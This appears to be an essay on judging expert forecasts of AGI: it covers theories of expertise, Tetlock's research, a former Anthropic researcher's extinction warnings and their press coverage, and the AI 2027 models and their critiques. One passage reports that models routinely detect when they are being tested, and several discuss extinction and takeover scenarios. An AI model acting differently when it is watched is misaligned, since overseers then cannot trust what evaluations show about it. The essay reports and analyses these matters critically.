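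*The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), by the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, distinguishes contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work well enough to advance it, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss the work intelligently without being able to do it. People gain interactional expertise by talking at length with those who do the work. Collins gained it in gravitational wave physics after decades of studying the physicists. In one test, he and a physicist answered the same seven questions, and nine researchers in the field compared the answers. Seven of the researchers could not tell who was the physicist, and the other two picked Collins.

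An engineer at Anthropic has contributory expertise in training models. A journalist who has spent years questioning such engineers may have interactional expertise. Collins and Evans thought this took long contact with practitioners, so someone who only reads newsletters about AI is unlikely to gain it. Nobody has shown contributory expertise in predicting AGI, because no prediction of its arrival has yet come true by an agreed definition. A good forecast would draw on machine learning, chip manufacturing, economics and forecasting itself. No one person can practise all four, so anyone who combines them has to rely on interactional expertise for some.

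### When a hunch deserves trust

People who work on AI often have a strong feeling about how soon AGI will come. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, examines when such feelings deserve trust. Klein admired the snap decisions of fire commanders, while Kahneman had spent a career documenting confident mistakes, but they agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable cues about what will happen next, and the person must have learned those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. A fire commander meets both conditions, because burning buildings behave in recognisable ways and a bad guess becomes obvious within minutes. Someone who picks shares for the long term meets neither but may feel just as sure, and Kahneman and Klein warned against treating confidence as a sign of accuracy.

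A hunch about the date of AGI fails both tests, because there are no past cases to learn from and a forecaster who says 2040 will wait years for feedback. But the same person can have good intuitions about other tasks. A researcher who guesses whether a change to a model's training will help may find out within days, and after hundreds of such guesses, the researcher's hunches are useful. Forecasts of how models will score on benchmarks next year fall somewhere in between.

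Feedback can also mislead when a prediction affects the outcome. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of a doctor who seemed to have a gift for spotting patients about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and he gave them the disease because he did not wash his hands between patients. An executive's forecast of AGI could have a milder effect of this kind by attracting money that speeds up the research.

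These conditions apply to intuition. Forecasters can rely on intuition much less if they extend a measured trend and state their assumptions. Other people can then check the calculation, although the choice of assumptions may still be a hunch.

### What Tetlock found about political experts

The best-known study of expert forecasting is the psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). From the 1980s to 2003, Tetlock collected more than 27,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. A typical question had three possible outcomes, such as a country's growth rising, falling or staying about the same, and the experts gave each a probability. Tetlock compared their scores with those of simple rules, such as giving every outcome an equal chance or assuming that recent trends would continue.

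On average, the experts did about as well as a rule that gave every outcome an equal chance, and worse than the better statistical extrapolations. Specialists were hardly more accurate about their own subject than experts from other fields who followed the news. Style of thinking made more difference, and experts who explained everything by one big idea did worse than those who drew on several and corrected themselves. The experts the media sought out most tended to be overconfident.

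Tetlock's questions concerned elections, wars and economies, mostly over a few years, so the results don't transfer directly to AI. Some technical trends are much steadier than politics. The number of transistors on a chip, for example, doubled about every two years for decades, which gave forecasters who knew the trend an advantage. But AGI forecasts concern a threshold whose definition is disputed, and they often look further ahead than Tetlock's experts could reliably predict. The warnings about fame and pet theories probably apply to AI better than the exact scores do.

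The success of simple extrapolation in Tetlock's research can support bold forecasts of AI, although people sometimes cite him to dismiss them. Extending METR's time horizon trend from spring 2026 gives 2027 as the year AI can complete software tasks that take people eight hours, three years before the median LEAP expert's date.

### How a novice can choose between experts

Non-experts can't settle a disagreement between two specialists themselves. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman lists five kinds of evidence they can use to decide which one to trust: the experts' arguments, their track records, their interests and biases, how many other experts agree with them, and the judgement of others who can assess their expertise.

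Novices usually can't check the premises of a technical argument, but they can notice whether one side answers the other's objections. This test works poorly when both sides are well prepared. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the forecasters Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo debated whether an explosion in AI progress will produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put the chance at around 20% and Kokotajlo at over 50%, and both said the difference was not huge. A listener could not have picked a winner, but could have learned that a well-informed sceptic still takes the possibility seriously.

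Credentials and recommendations are easier to use. In *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, the political site Talking Points Memo recommended Marcus to its readers as a "highly respected" critic of AI. The value of such a recommendation depends on how well the recommender can judge the subject, and political journalists are not obviously better at this than their readers. Professorships and Nobel prizes reward research, so they are good evidence that someone understands AI but weak evidence that they can predict when AGI will arrive.

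Financial interests are often public, as with Nvidia's stake in OpenAI. They are a reason to ask for more evidence from both optimists and skeptics, since a skeptic may also have a book to sell or a reputation for doubt to protect. Selection bias is harder to see. People who think AGI is impossible rarely join a company set up to build it, so its staff can be sincere and still not represent the range of expert opinion.

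Goldman thought track records especially useful because a novice who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still check whether the predicted eclipse happens. There has been no such test for AGI yet, though shorter-range AI forecasts can be checked. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that runaway self-improvement was months away. The engineer was wrong, but a single remembered miss is not a track record, and the story leaves out insiders who made better guesses.

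Goldman showed that counting the experts who endorse a claim, which seems the simplest way to judge it, can mislead when some of them only repeat others. Suppose a reader gives a claim a 20% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 4. An expert who is twice as likely to endorse a true claim as a false one then endorses it. The odds double to 2 to 4, or 33%. If two more experts of the same quality reach the same view independently, the odds double twice more, to 8 to 4, or 67%. But if those two repeat whatever the first one says, they would have agreed whether the claim was true or false, so the chance stays at 33%.

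Most cases fall between these extremes. A colleague who learned the idea from the first expert still adds some evidence if they would have spoken up on finding a mistake. But AI researchers often share employers, friends and data, so a thousand signatures are worth far fewer than a thousand independent judgements. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, described the related idea of an information cascade, in which people stop weighing their own evidence because so many others seem to agree. A cascade can spread a true belief as easily as a false one, so the number of people who agree is little evidence of whether the belief is true.

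### Five groups compared

| Group | What they know | What they often lack | What they stand to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company leaders | Unreleased models, budgets and plans | A scored forecasting record, and distance from their own plans | Investment, staff, customers and political influence |
| Laboratory researchers | How training works now and where models fail | A view of rival companies and the wider economy, and freedom to publish | Pay, shares and a sense that their work matters |
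| Academic researchers | A wider range of methods and their limits | Access to the largest models and enough computing power | Grants, and credit for whichever approach they favour |
| Economists | How earlier technologies changed work and output | The technical knowledge to judge what models will soon do | Little directly, apart from reputation and advisory work |
| Forecasters | How to set probabilities and revise them | Technical depth, and proof that their skill extends over decades | Reputation, donations and an audience for striking predictions |

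80,000 Hours considers AI company leaders too optimistic, but doesn't discard their views, since they were among the most accurate about recent progress. Their access to unreleased models helps most with forecasts for the next year or so. It helps less with questions about 2040, which depend on discoveries that nobody inside or outside the companies has made yet.

Economists have almost the opposite strengths. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% in total over ten years. He calculated this from the share of tasks that AI could affect and the savings on each. Economists are well placed to connect those numbers to national output, but they have to get the estimate of which tasks AI can do from elsewhere, and it goes out of date whenever the models improve. If AI becomes much more capable than Acemoglu assumed,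 his estimate could be far too low even if his method is sound.

Forecasters who know more about AI tend to be more enthusiastic about it. 80,000 Hours notes that the superforecasters in a 2022 tournament knew little about AI. Samotsvety, a team with an outstanding record, had studied it much more closely, but probably because its members already thought it was important. It's hard to find people who have spent years studying AI but didn't think from the start that it mattered, so readers have to allow for either a forecaster's limited knowledge or their prior belief that AI is important.

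Researchers at AI labs should get the most weight on what next year's models will do. Economists have more to offer on whether those models will change employment, and forecasters on how to turn these judgments into a probability.

### An informed outsider changes his mind

Dwarkesh Patel is a good example of interactional expertise, because he doesn't build AI models himself but interviews the people who do, at great length, for a popular podcast. For his September 2026 episode *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, he brought three researchers together to hear "what's actually happening at the frontier".

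Patel had been well known for predicting longer timelines to AGI. In his June 2025 essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, he called models' inability to keep learning a huge bottleneck. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) was still "moderately bearish in the short term". He noted that AI companies were laboriously training models in one skill after another, such as using a web browser, and argued that this made little sense if a machine that learned like a person was close.

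On 13 November 2026, Patel announced in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he had changed his mind. Earlier that year, he would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. He now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030, plausibly as early as 2027.

Part of his evidence was about AI research. METR had spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that progress there on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI. Anthropic reported that its Claude models led more than 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the researchers who used coding agents most increased their use from about $1,000 worth a day to over $7,000 in one summer.

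The rest of Patel's argument drew on mathematics. In about three years, models had gone from failing to add four-digit numbers reliably to solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that the models showed very little sign of producing powerful questions or opening new fields. Patel accepted this but replied that it matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want new concepts, whereas AI companies mainly want to know which recipe trains a better model, and they can find out by testing. Persistence and a wide knowledge of existing ideas help a lot with that kind of work.

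Patel states his old view, his new one and the reasons for the change, so readers can see where to disagree. OpenAI's figure measures spending, which can rise sevenfold without research going seven times faster. METR's finding covers well-scoped tasks, but choosing what to work on is a large part of research. The step from AI research to "every field" is the weakest, since nobody can test a legal strategy as quickly as a training recipe.

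One reader, who used AI every day at work and saw no sign of what Patel described, asked whether Patel had a real job in which he did the same. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel replies that he does use AI daily, though whether he has a real job is "debatable", and that he spent a year and a half arguing that poor learning holds models back at work. The reader's experience is good evidence about one workplace, but weak evidence of how fast AI is speeding up research at Anthropic.

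Goldman's problem of independence also arises here. Patel thanks Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, for working with him on significant parts of the essay. The AI Futures Project, which published that scenario, shortened its timelines the same month, after the same METR report. These two changes of view are therefore weaker evidence than two independent ones would be. Patel is also not wholly disinterested, since the page for his September episode advertises an AI assistant, Grok Bot.

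### What Jacob Coxon was in a position to know

Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, had the inside experience that Patel lacks. His thread on X mixes things he had seen, things he inferred and things he feared. In its central post, which Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes at length, he wrote that AI's builders "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. He added that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private.

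Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, gave the most useful reply because he separated what Coxon could speak to from what lay outside his expertise. Marcus wrote that Coxon, after about three years at the two companies, could presumably testify to common, if not universal, thinking there. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, confirmed the belief and put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade". That period runs to 2036, several years beyond Coxon's date. The difference is easy to miss because Hubinger's post begins "Jacob is correct". According to Lichtenberg, two more Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed Coxon's account.

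These three are excellent sources on what people at Anthropic think. They give us much less reason to believe that those people are right, because all three work in the same place and have probably seen much of the same evidence.

Coxon gave other first-hand testimony in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He said that models detecting when somebody is testing them was "just a daily fact" of the work. Although he had accused the companies of "gambling with our lives," he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners later, which is a reasonable inference about incentives but not something he had witnessed.

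His predictions went further. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, says he wrote that AI systems would soon be "superhuman", able to hack into anything, transform whole fields overnight and gain real power. Someone who has worked on leading models has a better sense than most of how fast they are improving, so his view deserves some weight. It is still a forecast, with no probability and no date more exact than "soon".

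Human extinction requires more steps, and Marcus objected that knowing how to build AI doesn't help with most of them. Even a superintelligent machine that wanted to kill everyone would need a way to do it while people fought back, and Marcus saw no sign that Coxon or his allies understood war. He also noted that Coxon had not set out an argument for how extinction would happen. These objections are a strong reason to doubt confident predictions of extinction, but they don't establish Marcus's own headline, which is also an unqualified prediction. Marcus is a cognitive scientist and no more a specialist in war than Coxon is.

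Television mostly failed to distinguish between these kinds of claim. Coxon appeared on CNN with Anderson Cooper the day after the thread, on ABC that Sunday, and on public television in PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns* (2026) the following week. TMZ's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026) reports that he told Cooper current AI is not a threat to civilisation, but that he is frightened by how fast it is improving. The same article presents the claim about AI killing everyone by the end of the decade as Coxon's own belief, although his post had attributed it to the people building AI. Huamani's report kept the attribution. CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026) put the most alarming phrase in the headline and a comparison with *The Terminator* in the summary.

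The summary of ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) calls Coxon "a former safety researcher", which makes him sound like a specialist in the danger he described. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* lists OpenAI's GPT-4o model among his projects, and Marcus mentions a technical team at OpenAI, but neither refers to safety research. The Daily Wire (2026), by contrast, complained that a "random guy" was appearing on every channel as an expert. Coxon was a knowledgeable source on the companies, but his worrying view on extinction was an intelligent person's opinion rather than an expert's.

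Some of Coxon's critics also got his career wrong. In *I don't believe AI will kill us all*, Tenbarge (2026) repeated a report that he had spent about six weeks at Anthropic, but said it might have been a few months. Coxon told Axios it was four months. Others called him an entry-level employee, which Marcus dismissed as absurd because Coxon had worked at OpenAI for more than two years. Marcus also found no real evidence for a thread that portrayed Coxon as a Democratic operative.

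Coxon also has a financial interest in AI. He left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there would have vested, and said he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". That is true, but he still owns shares in OpenAI.

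## What separates informed speculation from hype?

Jacob Coxon's career and shareholdings help a listener decide how far to trust him, but they don't settle whether his warning is well supported. People who can't follow a technical argument can still check nine features of how a speaker makes a claim. Each is some evidence of reliability, but people can fake all of them.

### Nine features and how people fake them

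Informed speculation starts with a definition of AGI, because a speaker who doesn't say what would count can wait to see what happens and then choose a meaning that fits. A good definition lets a stranger apply it and get the same answer. A company can meet this standard and still mislead people by defining something easier. For example, it could define AGI as a score of 90% on a test its model had already passed. Its claim to have built AGI would then be almost worthless, even though it was precise and true by that definition.

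A probability and a range of dates show how confident a speaker is. Words such as "could" and "soon" leave this unclear, since "AGI could arrive by 2030" is true whether the chance is 2% or 90%. But people can easily make up a number, and "37%" sounds more carefully considered than "about a third" even if nobody calculated it.

The speaker should also explain how AGI would come about and what this assumes, so that listeners can find the step they doubt. A detailed scenario can mislead because each added step makes it more vivid but less likely. If each of five steps has an 80% chance, given the ones before it, the chance that all five happen is 33%.

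When other people can inspect the evidence, they can find mistakes in it, as they did with Astra's score of 99.9%. The usual way to fake this openness is to publish a large amount of material. A long appendix impresses people who don't read it, and its data may be accurate but have little to do with the conclusion.

Someone who states in advance what would change their mind accepts that their claim rules out some outcomes. "If time horizons stop growing for a year, I will halve my estimate" is a real commitment. Someone who says "I'll reconsider if we still don't have AGI in 2060" has committed to nothing that can be checked for more than thirty years.

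A forecaster who has looked hard for reasons to be wrong can usually answer the strongest opposing case. Matt Shumer's essay answered an easier one, from people who had last tried a chatbot in 2024, and didn't address programmers who used the latest tools and found them unreliable. A non-expert can ask whether a forecaster's opponents would recognise the description of their view.

When forecasters publicly revise their past forecasts, they give readers a record to judge and some evidence that they learn from mistakes. That evidence is much weaker if they change position so often that one version is bound to be right, or if they announce the flattering changes and quietly edit the rest.

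When speakers disclose their interests, readers can allow for bias. But a disclosure can also distract readers from a larger interest, as when a speaker mentions a small investment but not that their reputation is built on one prediction.

A headline should be no stronger than the article, since many people who share an article never open it. Writers can evade this standard by phrasing the boldest claim as a question or by quoting someone else making it.

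### Turning "AGI is two years away" into a forecast

If an executive said in December 2026 that "AGI is two years away", nobody could judge in 2028 whether the prediction was right without first deciding what it meant.

Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* shows how to fix a real prediction of this kind. Anthropic had predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. The post restates the prediction so that events could prove it true or false, describes what progress would have to look like along the way, and puts the chance at about 6%. The author gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but wishes it had also made predictions about earlier stages.

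The executive's biggest choice is how to define "AGI". The claim would be very bold under the LEAP surveys' definition, which covers every desk job. If the executive only meant an AI that could take over AI research, the claim is much weaker, though it may be just as important.

"Away" might mean that a prototype works in a laboratory or that customers can buy the system. The prototype would probably come some months earlier, but outsiders couldn't examine it, so a forecast about a product is easier to score. "Two years" needs a calendar date, such as 31 December 2028, so that the executive can't push back the deadline by repeating the claim each year.

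The slogan also leaves out the probability, and listeners may assume it is close to 100%. The executive might actually believe there is a 10% chance of AGI arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029, 9% in 2030 and 6% in 2031, with smaller chances in later years. The most likely single year would then be 2028, so "two years away" would be true in a sense. But the chance of AGI by the end of 2028 would be only 25%, and the total wouldn't pass 50% until 2031, so "AGI probably not this decade" could also be an honest headline.

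A forecast also depends on its conditions. If those figures assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, a listener who sees a 20% chance of a pause long enough to prevent AGI before 2029 should cut the 25% to 20%. Forecasters can be vague about these conditions. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted that members of the AI Futures Project had been making different assumptions about slowdowns. They decided to assume from then on, for all their dates, that development would go as fast as was technically feasible.

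Somebody also has to decide whether the event has happened, and the executive should name the judges now, before anyone knows whom they will favour. An earlier signpost would help too, since it gives listeners something to check before 2028. With these choices made, the slogan becomes:

"I give a 25% chance that, by 31 December 2028, a company will be selling an AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every desk job, at no more than five times the cost of a human. I give the same outcome a chance of just over 50% by the end of 2031. A majority of a panel I name today will decide whether it has happened. I assume no government or agreement between companies slows development. If no AI on sale at the end of 2027 can prepare a mid-sized company's annual accounts without help, I will halve the figure for 2028."

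This claim would make a poor headline and is far more modest than the slogan, although the executive's beliefs have not changed.

### Nordmann's "if and then"

A forecast can include a probability and still mislead if people then act as though the event were certain. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann's *If and Then* (2007) describes how this happens in debates about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms. A sentence opens with a possible development and continues with a consequence that demands attention now, so that by the end an improbable future looks inevitable.

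One of Nordmann's examples is research on ageing. If people could ever conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was a kind of murder. Some enthusiasts drop the "if" and turn this question into a present duty, accusing anyone who doubts the research of complicity in murder, however unlikely the research is to succeed.

Graphs can have the same effect. In 2002, paralysed patients with brain implants could send a computer about 2 bits a minute. By 2006, the rate was 40. According to the draft minutes of a workshop, "a similar rate of progress" might bring the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann objected that nobody at the workshop had defended or questioned this assumption. He also doubted that the trend was relevant, because steering a device by concentrating may not be an early stage of transmitting thoughts. The same doubt applies to extending METR's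 time horizons for software to legal work.

Nordmann mainly objected that this habit makes remote possibilities look like foresight, and that it uses up ethical concern, which he considered scarce, on "incredible futures" while present technologies go unexamined. He contrasted it with global warming, where people first made sure the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it, instead of starting with a debate about the ethics of life under water.

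Nordmann applied the argument to AI as well. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had written that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI rests on a big assumption that could prove false, so people should consider the alternative. Nordmann thought this reversed the burden of proof, since it treated a lack of certainty as a reason to take something seriously. But Bostrom's claim is fairly modest, and it has held up well, since the median LEAP expert's answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

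In a 2008 reply to Nordmann, the philosopher Rebecca Roache argued that limiting ethical debate to likely developments would leave scientists without guidance about where their work might lead, and would rule out some of the most important ethical projects. If an outcome is bad enough, ordinary cost-benefit reasoning favours preparing for it even when it is very unlikely. For example, a 1% chance of a million deaths is as bad, on average, as 10,000 certain deaths. Roache concluded that speculation was a red herring, and that people should focus on whatever would do the most good. She had no objection if Nordmann was only asking scientists to be clear about what their visions would require.

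Each of them has some support from history. In *Speculative Ethics*, King, Whitaker and Jones recall that in 1999 the geneticist Francis Collins imagined a patient in 2010 whose doctor would choose preventive drugs based on a set of genetic tests. Medicine in 2010 was nowhere near that. Yet the Human Genome Project had spent 5% of its budget on ethical, legal and social questions, and that work helped people draft guidelines and laws on matters such as genetic information in insurance.

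In 1986 Eric Drexler described tiny self-replicating machines that might turn the world into "grey goo". The image dominated public ideas of nanotechnology for years, and King and colleagues think it probably took attention from less dramatic problems, such as whether the new materials were toxic. Drexler later said he wished he had never coined the term "grey goo".

Roache is right that a small chance of catastrophe can deserve a lot of attention. But her argument requires a probability backed by some reasoning, because a large enough harm multiplied by any invented probability will outweigh everything else. Nordmann's objection is most useful as a check on conclusions that follow an "if". Someone who says "if AI takes over AI research next year, governments must act now" should still be able to say how likely the "if" is.

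### AI 2027 and the model behind it

The AI Futures Project has published more of its reasoning than almost anyone else who forecasts AGI, so readers can see both what the nine features achieve and where they fall short. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, is a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. In one ending the leading developers slow down, and in the other they race. The scenario's stated goal was predictive accuracy, and its authors planned prizes for the best rival scenarios. Eli Lifland, one of the five authors, said in a podcast interview (AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that they had found no good scenario that tried to follow events all the way through.

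The year in the title *AI 2027* was earlier than its team's median forecasts. On launch day, co-author Scott Alexander asked in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* whether the team really thought things would move this fast, and answered "Sort of no". Daniel Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028, and the others' medians were later still. They kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the single most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as faster than about 80% of the possibilities. In November 2025 the team added a note about this to the scenario's page, where readers were more likely to see it.

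The group forecasts a series of milestones. AI counts as an "automated coder" when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It counts as a "superhuman AI researcher" when the company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. "Top-expert-dominating AI", which is what the group means by AGI, is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The 2025 model used an earlier milestone, the "superhuman coder", which would do an AI researcher's job thirty times as fast as a person and at a thirtieth of the cost.

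One version of that model started from METR's time horizon at 80% success, which was 15 minutes and doubling about every 4.5 months. The forecasters then judged how long the horizon would have to be for an AI to be a superhuman coder. Nikola Jurkovic said a month and a half of work, and Lifland said ten years. At a constant doubling time, the horizon would reach Jurkovic's threshold after about ten doublings, or 45 months, and Lifland's after about sixteen, or just over six years.

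The team also gave about 40% probability to a faster curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third 3.65, and *n* doublings take 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months. This curve reaches Jurkovic's threshold in about 29 months and Lifland's in about 37. The 80-fold difference between their thresholds therefore changes the arrival date by only eight months.

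However large *n* gets, the total never reaches 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite at 45 months. The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, made this the centre of a long attack, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), pointing out that an AI that could manage only a nanosecond of work in 2025 would still become a superhuman coder before the end of 2029. These results leave out the speed-up from AI helping with AI research, which the team then applied to both curves.

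titotal found other problems. The 10% had no range of uncertainty, although the result depended heavily on it. The team's preferred method began with the date when AI would match the best humans on a test of research engineering. The write-up showed a curve fitted to past scores, but the code used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves. A graph that the team shared widely did not come from the model at all. titotal then drew six curves that arguably fitted METR's eleven data points, and they put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never.

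The broader charge is false precision. A casual reader who sees five appendices and a codebase will assume that the data produced the date, when it depended heavily on the forecasters' judgement. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied to the critique, agreed to correct several mistakes and paid titotal a $500 bounty. They maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility and that nobody had a better model. Lifland also agreed that so many adjustable numbers were a reason to distrust the forecast. He hesitated to add a prominent notice about this because outsiders might dismiss the work as useless, though he admitted this could be motivated reasoning.

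*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* objects that titotal's critique sometimes demands too close a fit to past data and did not need the word "bad" in its title. *The practical value of flawed models* praises the critique. Its author had also distrusted the faster curve and set that curve's probability to about zero when trying out the code.

titotal's criticisms badly damage the model's claim to precision but do much less to the idea that superhuman coders might come soon. Four of the six rival curves reach both forecasters' thresholds by 2031, and titotal offered no forecast to replace the team's. The best way to read the 2025 model is as a careful statement of what several well-informed people believed, with enough detail for a stranger to find the errors. titotal could not have done the same to "AGI is two years away".

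### Later, then earlier

Kokotajlo's median year for AGI was about 2070 in 2018 and 2027 by the end of 2022, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. In the nine months between the release of *AI 2027* and January 2026, his median moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to 2035. A new model contributed to the change. It put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had, largely because the team now expected AI to speed up research less before that point, according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

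The press treated this as a retreat. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* described the team as "backpedaling", and The Guardian reported that a leading expert had delayed the possible destruction of humanity. The team complained that The Guardian and others had compared the team's earlier most likely year with a new median or with the model's output, which exaggerated the change. Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years. Forecasters who publicly revise their dates can expect headlines like these, and most people who make claims about AGI avoid them by never giving a date.

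By April 2026 the dates were moving the other way. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. New models had kept up METR's faster recent trend, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a steady four-month doubling, that lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

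In August the group added two more methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on "coding uplift", which is how many times faster a company's software engineers work with AI. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the simple version of the uplift method tracks the excess over 1. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the excess doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would need an uplift of 20. For the excess to grow from 1 to 19 takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives spring 2028.

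However, the starting figure is uncertain. Anthropic's employees estimated their own uplift at about 4 on average, while a METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low. With everything else unchanged, an uplift of 4 gives a date of autumn 2027, and an uplift of 1.2 gives spring 2029.

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods "independently" gave nearly the same date. But he had chosen the inputs to all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three forecasters would be. He said he had not worked out the results beforehand, but the authors acknowledged that they might still have leaned towards their existing views.

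Less than three months later, METR published its findings from inside Anthropic and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration there. The team calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even under Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive one, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they looked for what had gone wrong with the model and came to no strong conclusion.

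They nevertheless changed their forecasts substantially. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Now everyone on the team thought one would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development, and their estimates of the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. Several simple extrapolations pointed to dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. However, the METR report influenced the team most, and METR had said it would not be surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. METR also carried out its investigation inside Anthropic, so outsiders can't repeat it.

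Mowshowitz asked why forecasters had needed to hear it from METR when Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying the same about their own pace for months. He thought many of the forecast changes were overdue. A reader could instead conclude that a forecast that moves this far after one report could move back after the next.

The second half of the post's title is "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". "Looks like" is a hedge, but the title omits the condition about slowing down and the fact that some of the authors gave only a 35% chance that AI could do all white-collar work before 2028. The authors kept Nordmann's "if" in the text, writing that if a superhuman AI researcher is coming in 2027, "it is incredibly urgent to pause", but someone who read only the title would think that condition had already been met.

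### How the team graded itself

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the first months of the AI 2027 scenario with what happened. It estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, so a change the scenario placed a year away would take about eighteen months. The scenario's prediction of $18 billion for OpenAI's annual revenue was slightly too low, as the actual figure reached about $20 billion. It also predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, would be 85% by mid-2025, but the actual score was 74.5%.

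People who grade their own predictions have many chances to be lenient. Lifland and Kokotajlo could have reported a pace of 75% by averaging over every prediction, but they reported a lower figure, averaged over categories, because they thought it was fairer. Their grade for time horizons depends on the baseline. Progress was at 104% of the pace of a typical run of the model that matched the scenario's dates, but only 66% of the pace on the graph the team had published, which contained an error. Most people who remembered the prediction would have had that graph in mind.

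The team raised its overall estimate to about 75% in July and gave a range of 70% to 90% in August. By then it had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions from the calculation, including the SWE-bench prediction it had missed, so the August estimate doesn't measure quite the same thing as the first. In the August post, the team also conceded that China had not consolidated its AI companies into one national effort, a central event in the scenario's account of mid-2026.

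Even so, the grading is unusually useful to non-experts because the predictions were specific enough for anyone to compare with events, and the team published its incorrect predictions along with the correct ones.

### Three claims compared

The table compares the AI Futures Project's November forecast, Shumer's essay and OpenAI's launch of Astra on the nine features. The last column covers the written announcement and Greg Brockman's remarks to reporters, because most of the AGI headlines came from the remarks.

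| Feature | AI Futures Project | Shumer's essay | OpenAI's launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable definition | Mostly. Milestones are explicit, but some depend on what a company "would rather" do | Weak. "Work independently" has no success rate | No. Brockman called AGI "fuzzy" |
| Probability and dates | Yes, with differences between authors | Dates but no probability | Neither |
| Mechanism and assumptions | Yes. AI speeds up AI research, and nobody slows it down | Partly. He extends a trend in software to other work | None for the claim about AGI |
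| Evidence others can inspect | Mostly, though METR's work inside Anthropic is hard to repeat | METR's data, but not his own experience | Test scores, with important conditions in a footnote |
| What would change their minds | Partly. They track events against the scenario | No. He called the debate "over" | No. Readers could decide for themselves |
| Answer to the best opposing case | Yes. They answered titotal and paid a bounty | No. He described opponents as out of date or self-interested | No. The page quoted ARC Prize's praise and left out its caveat |
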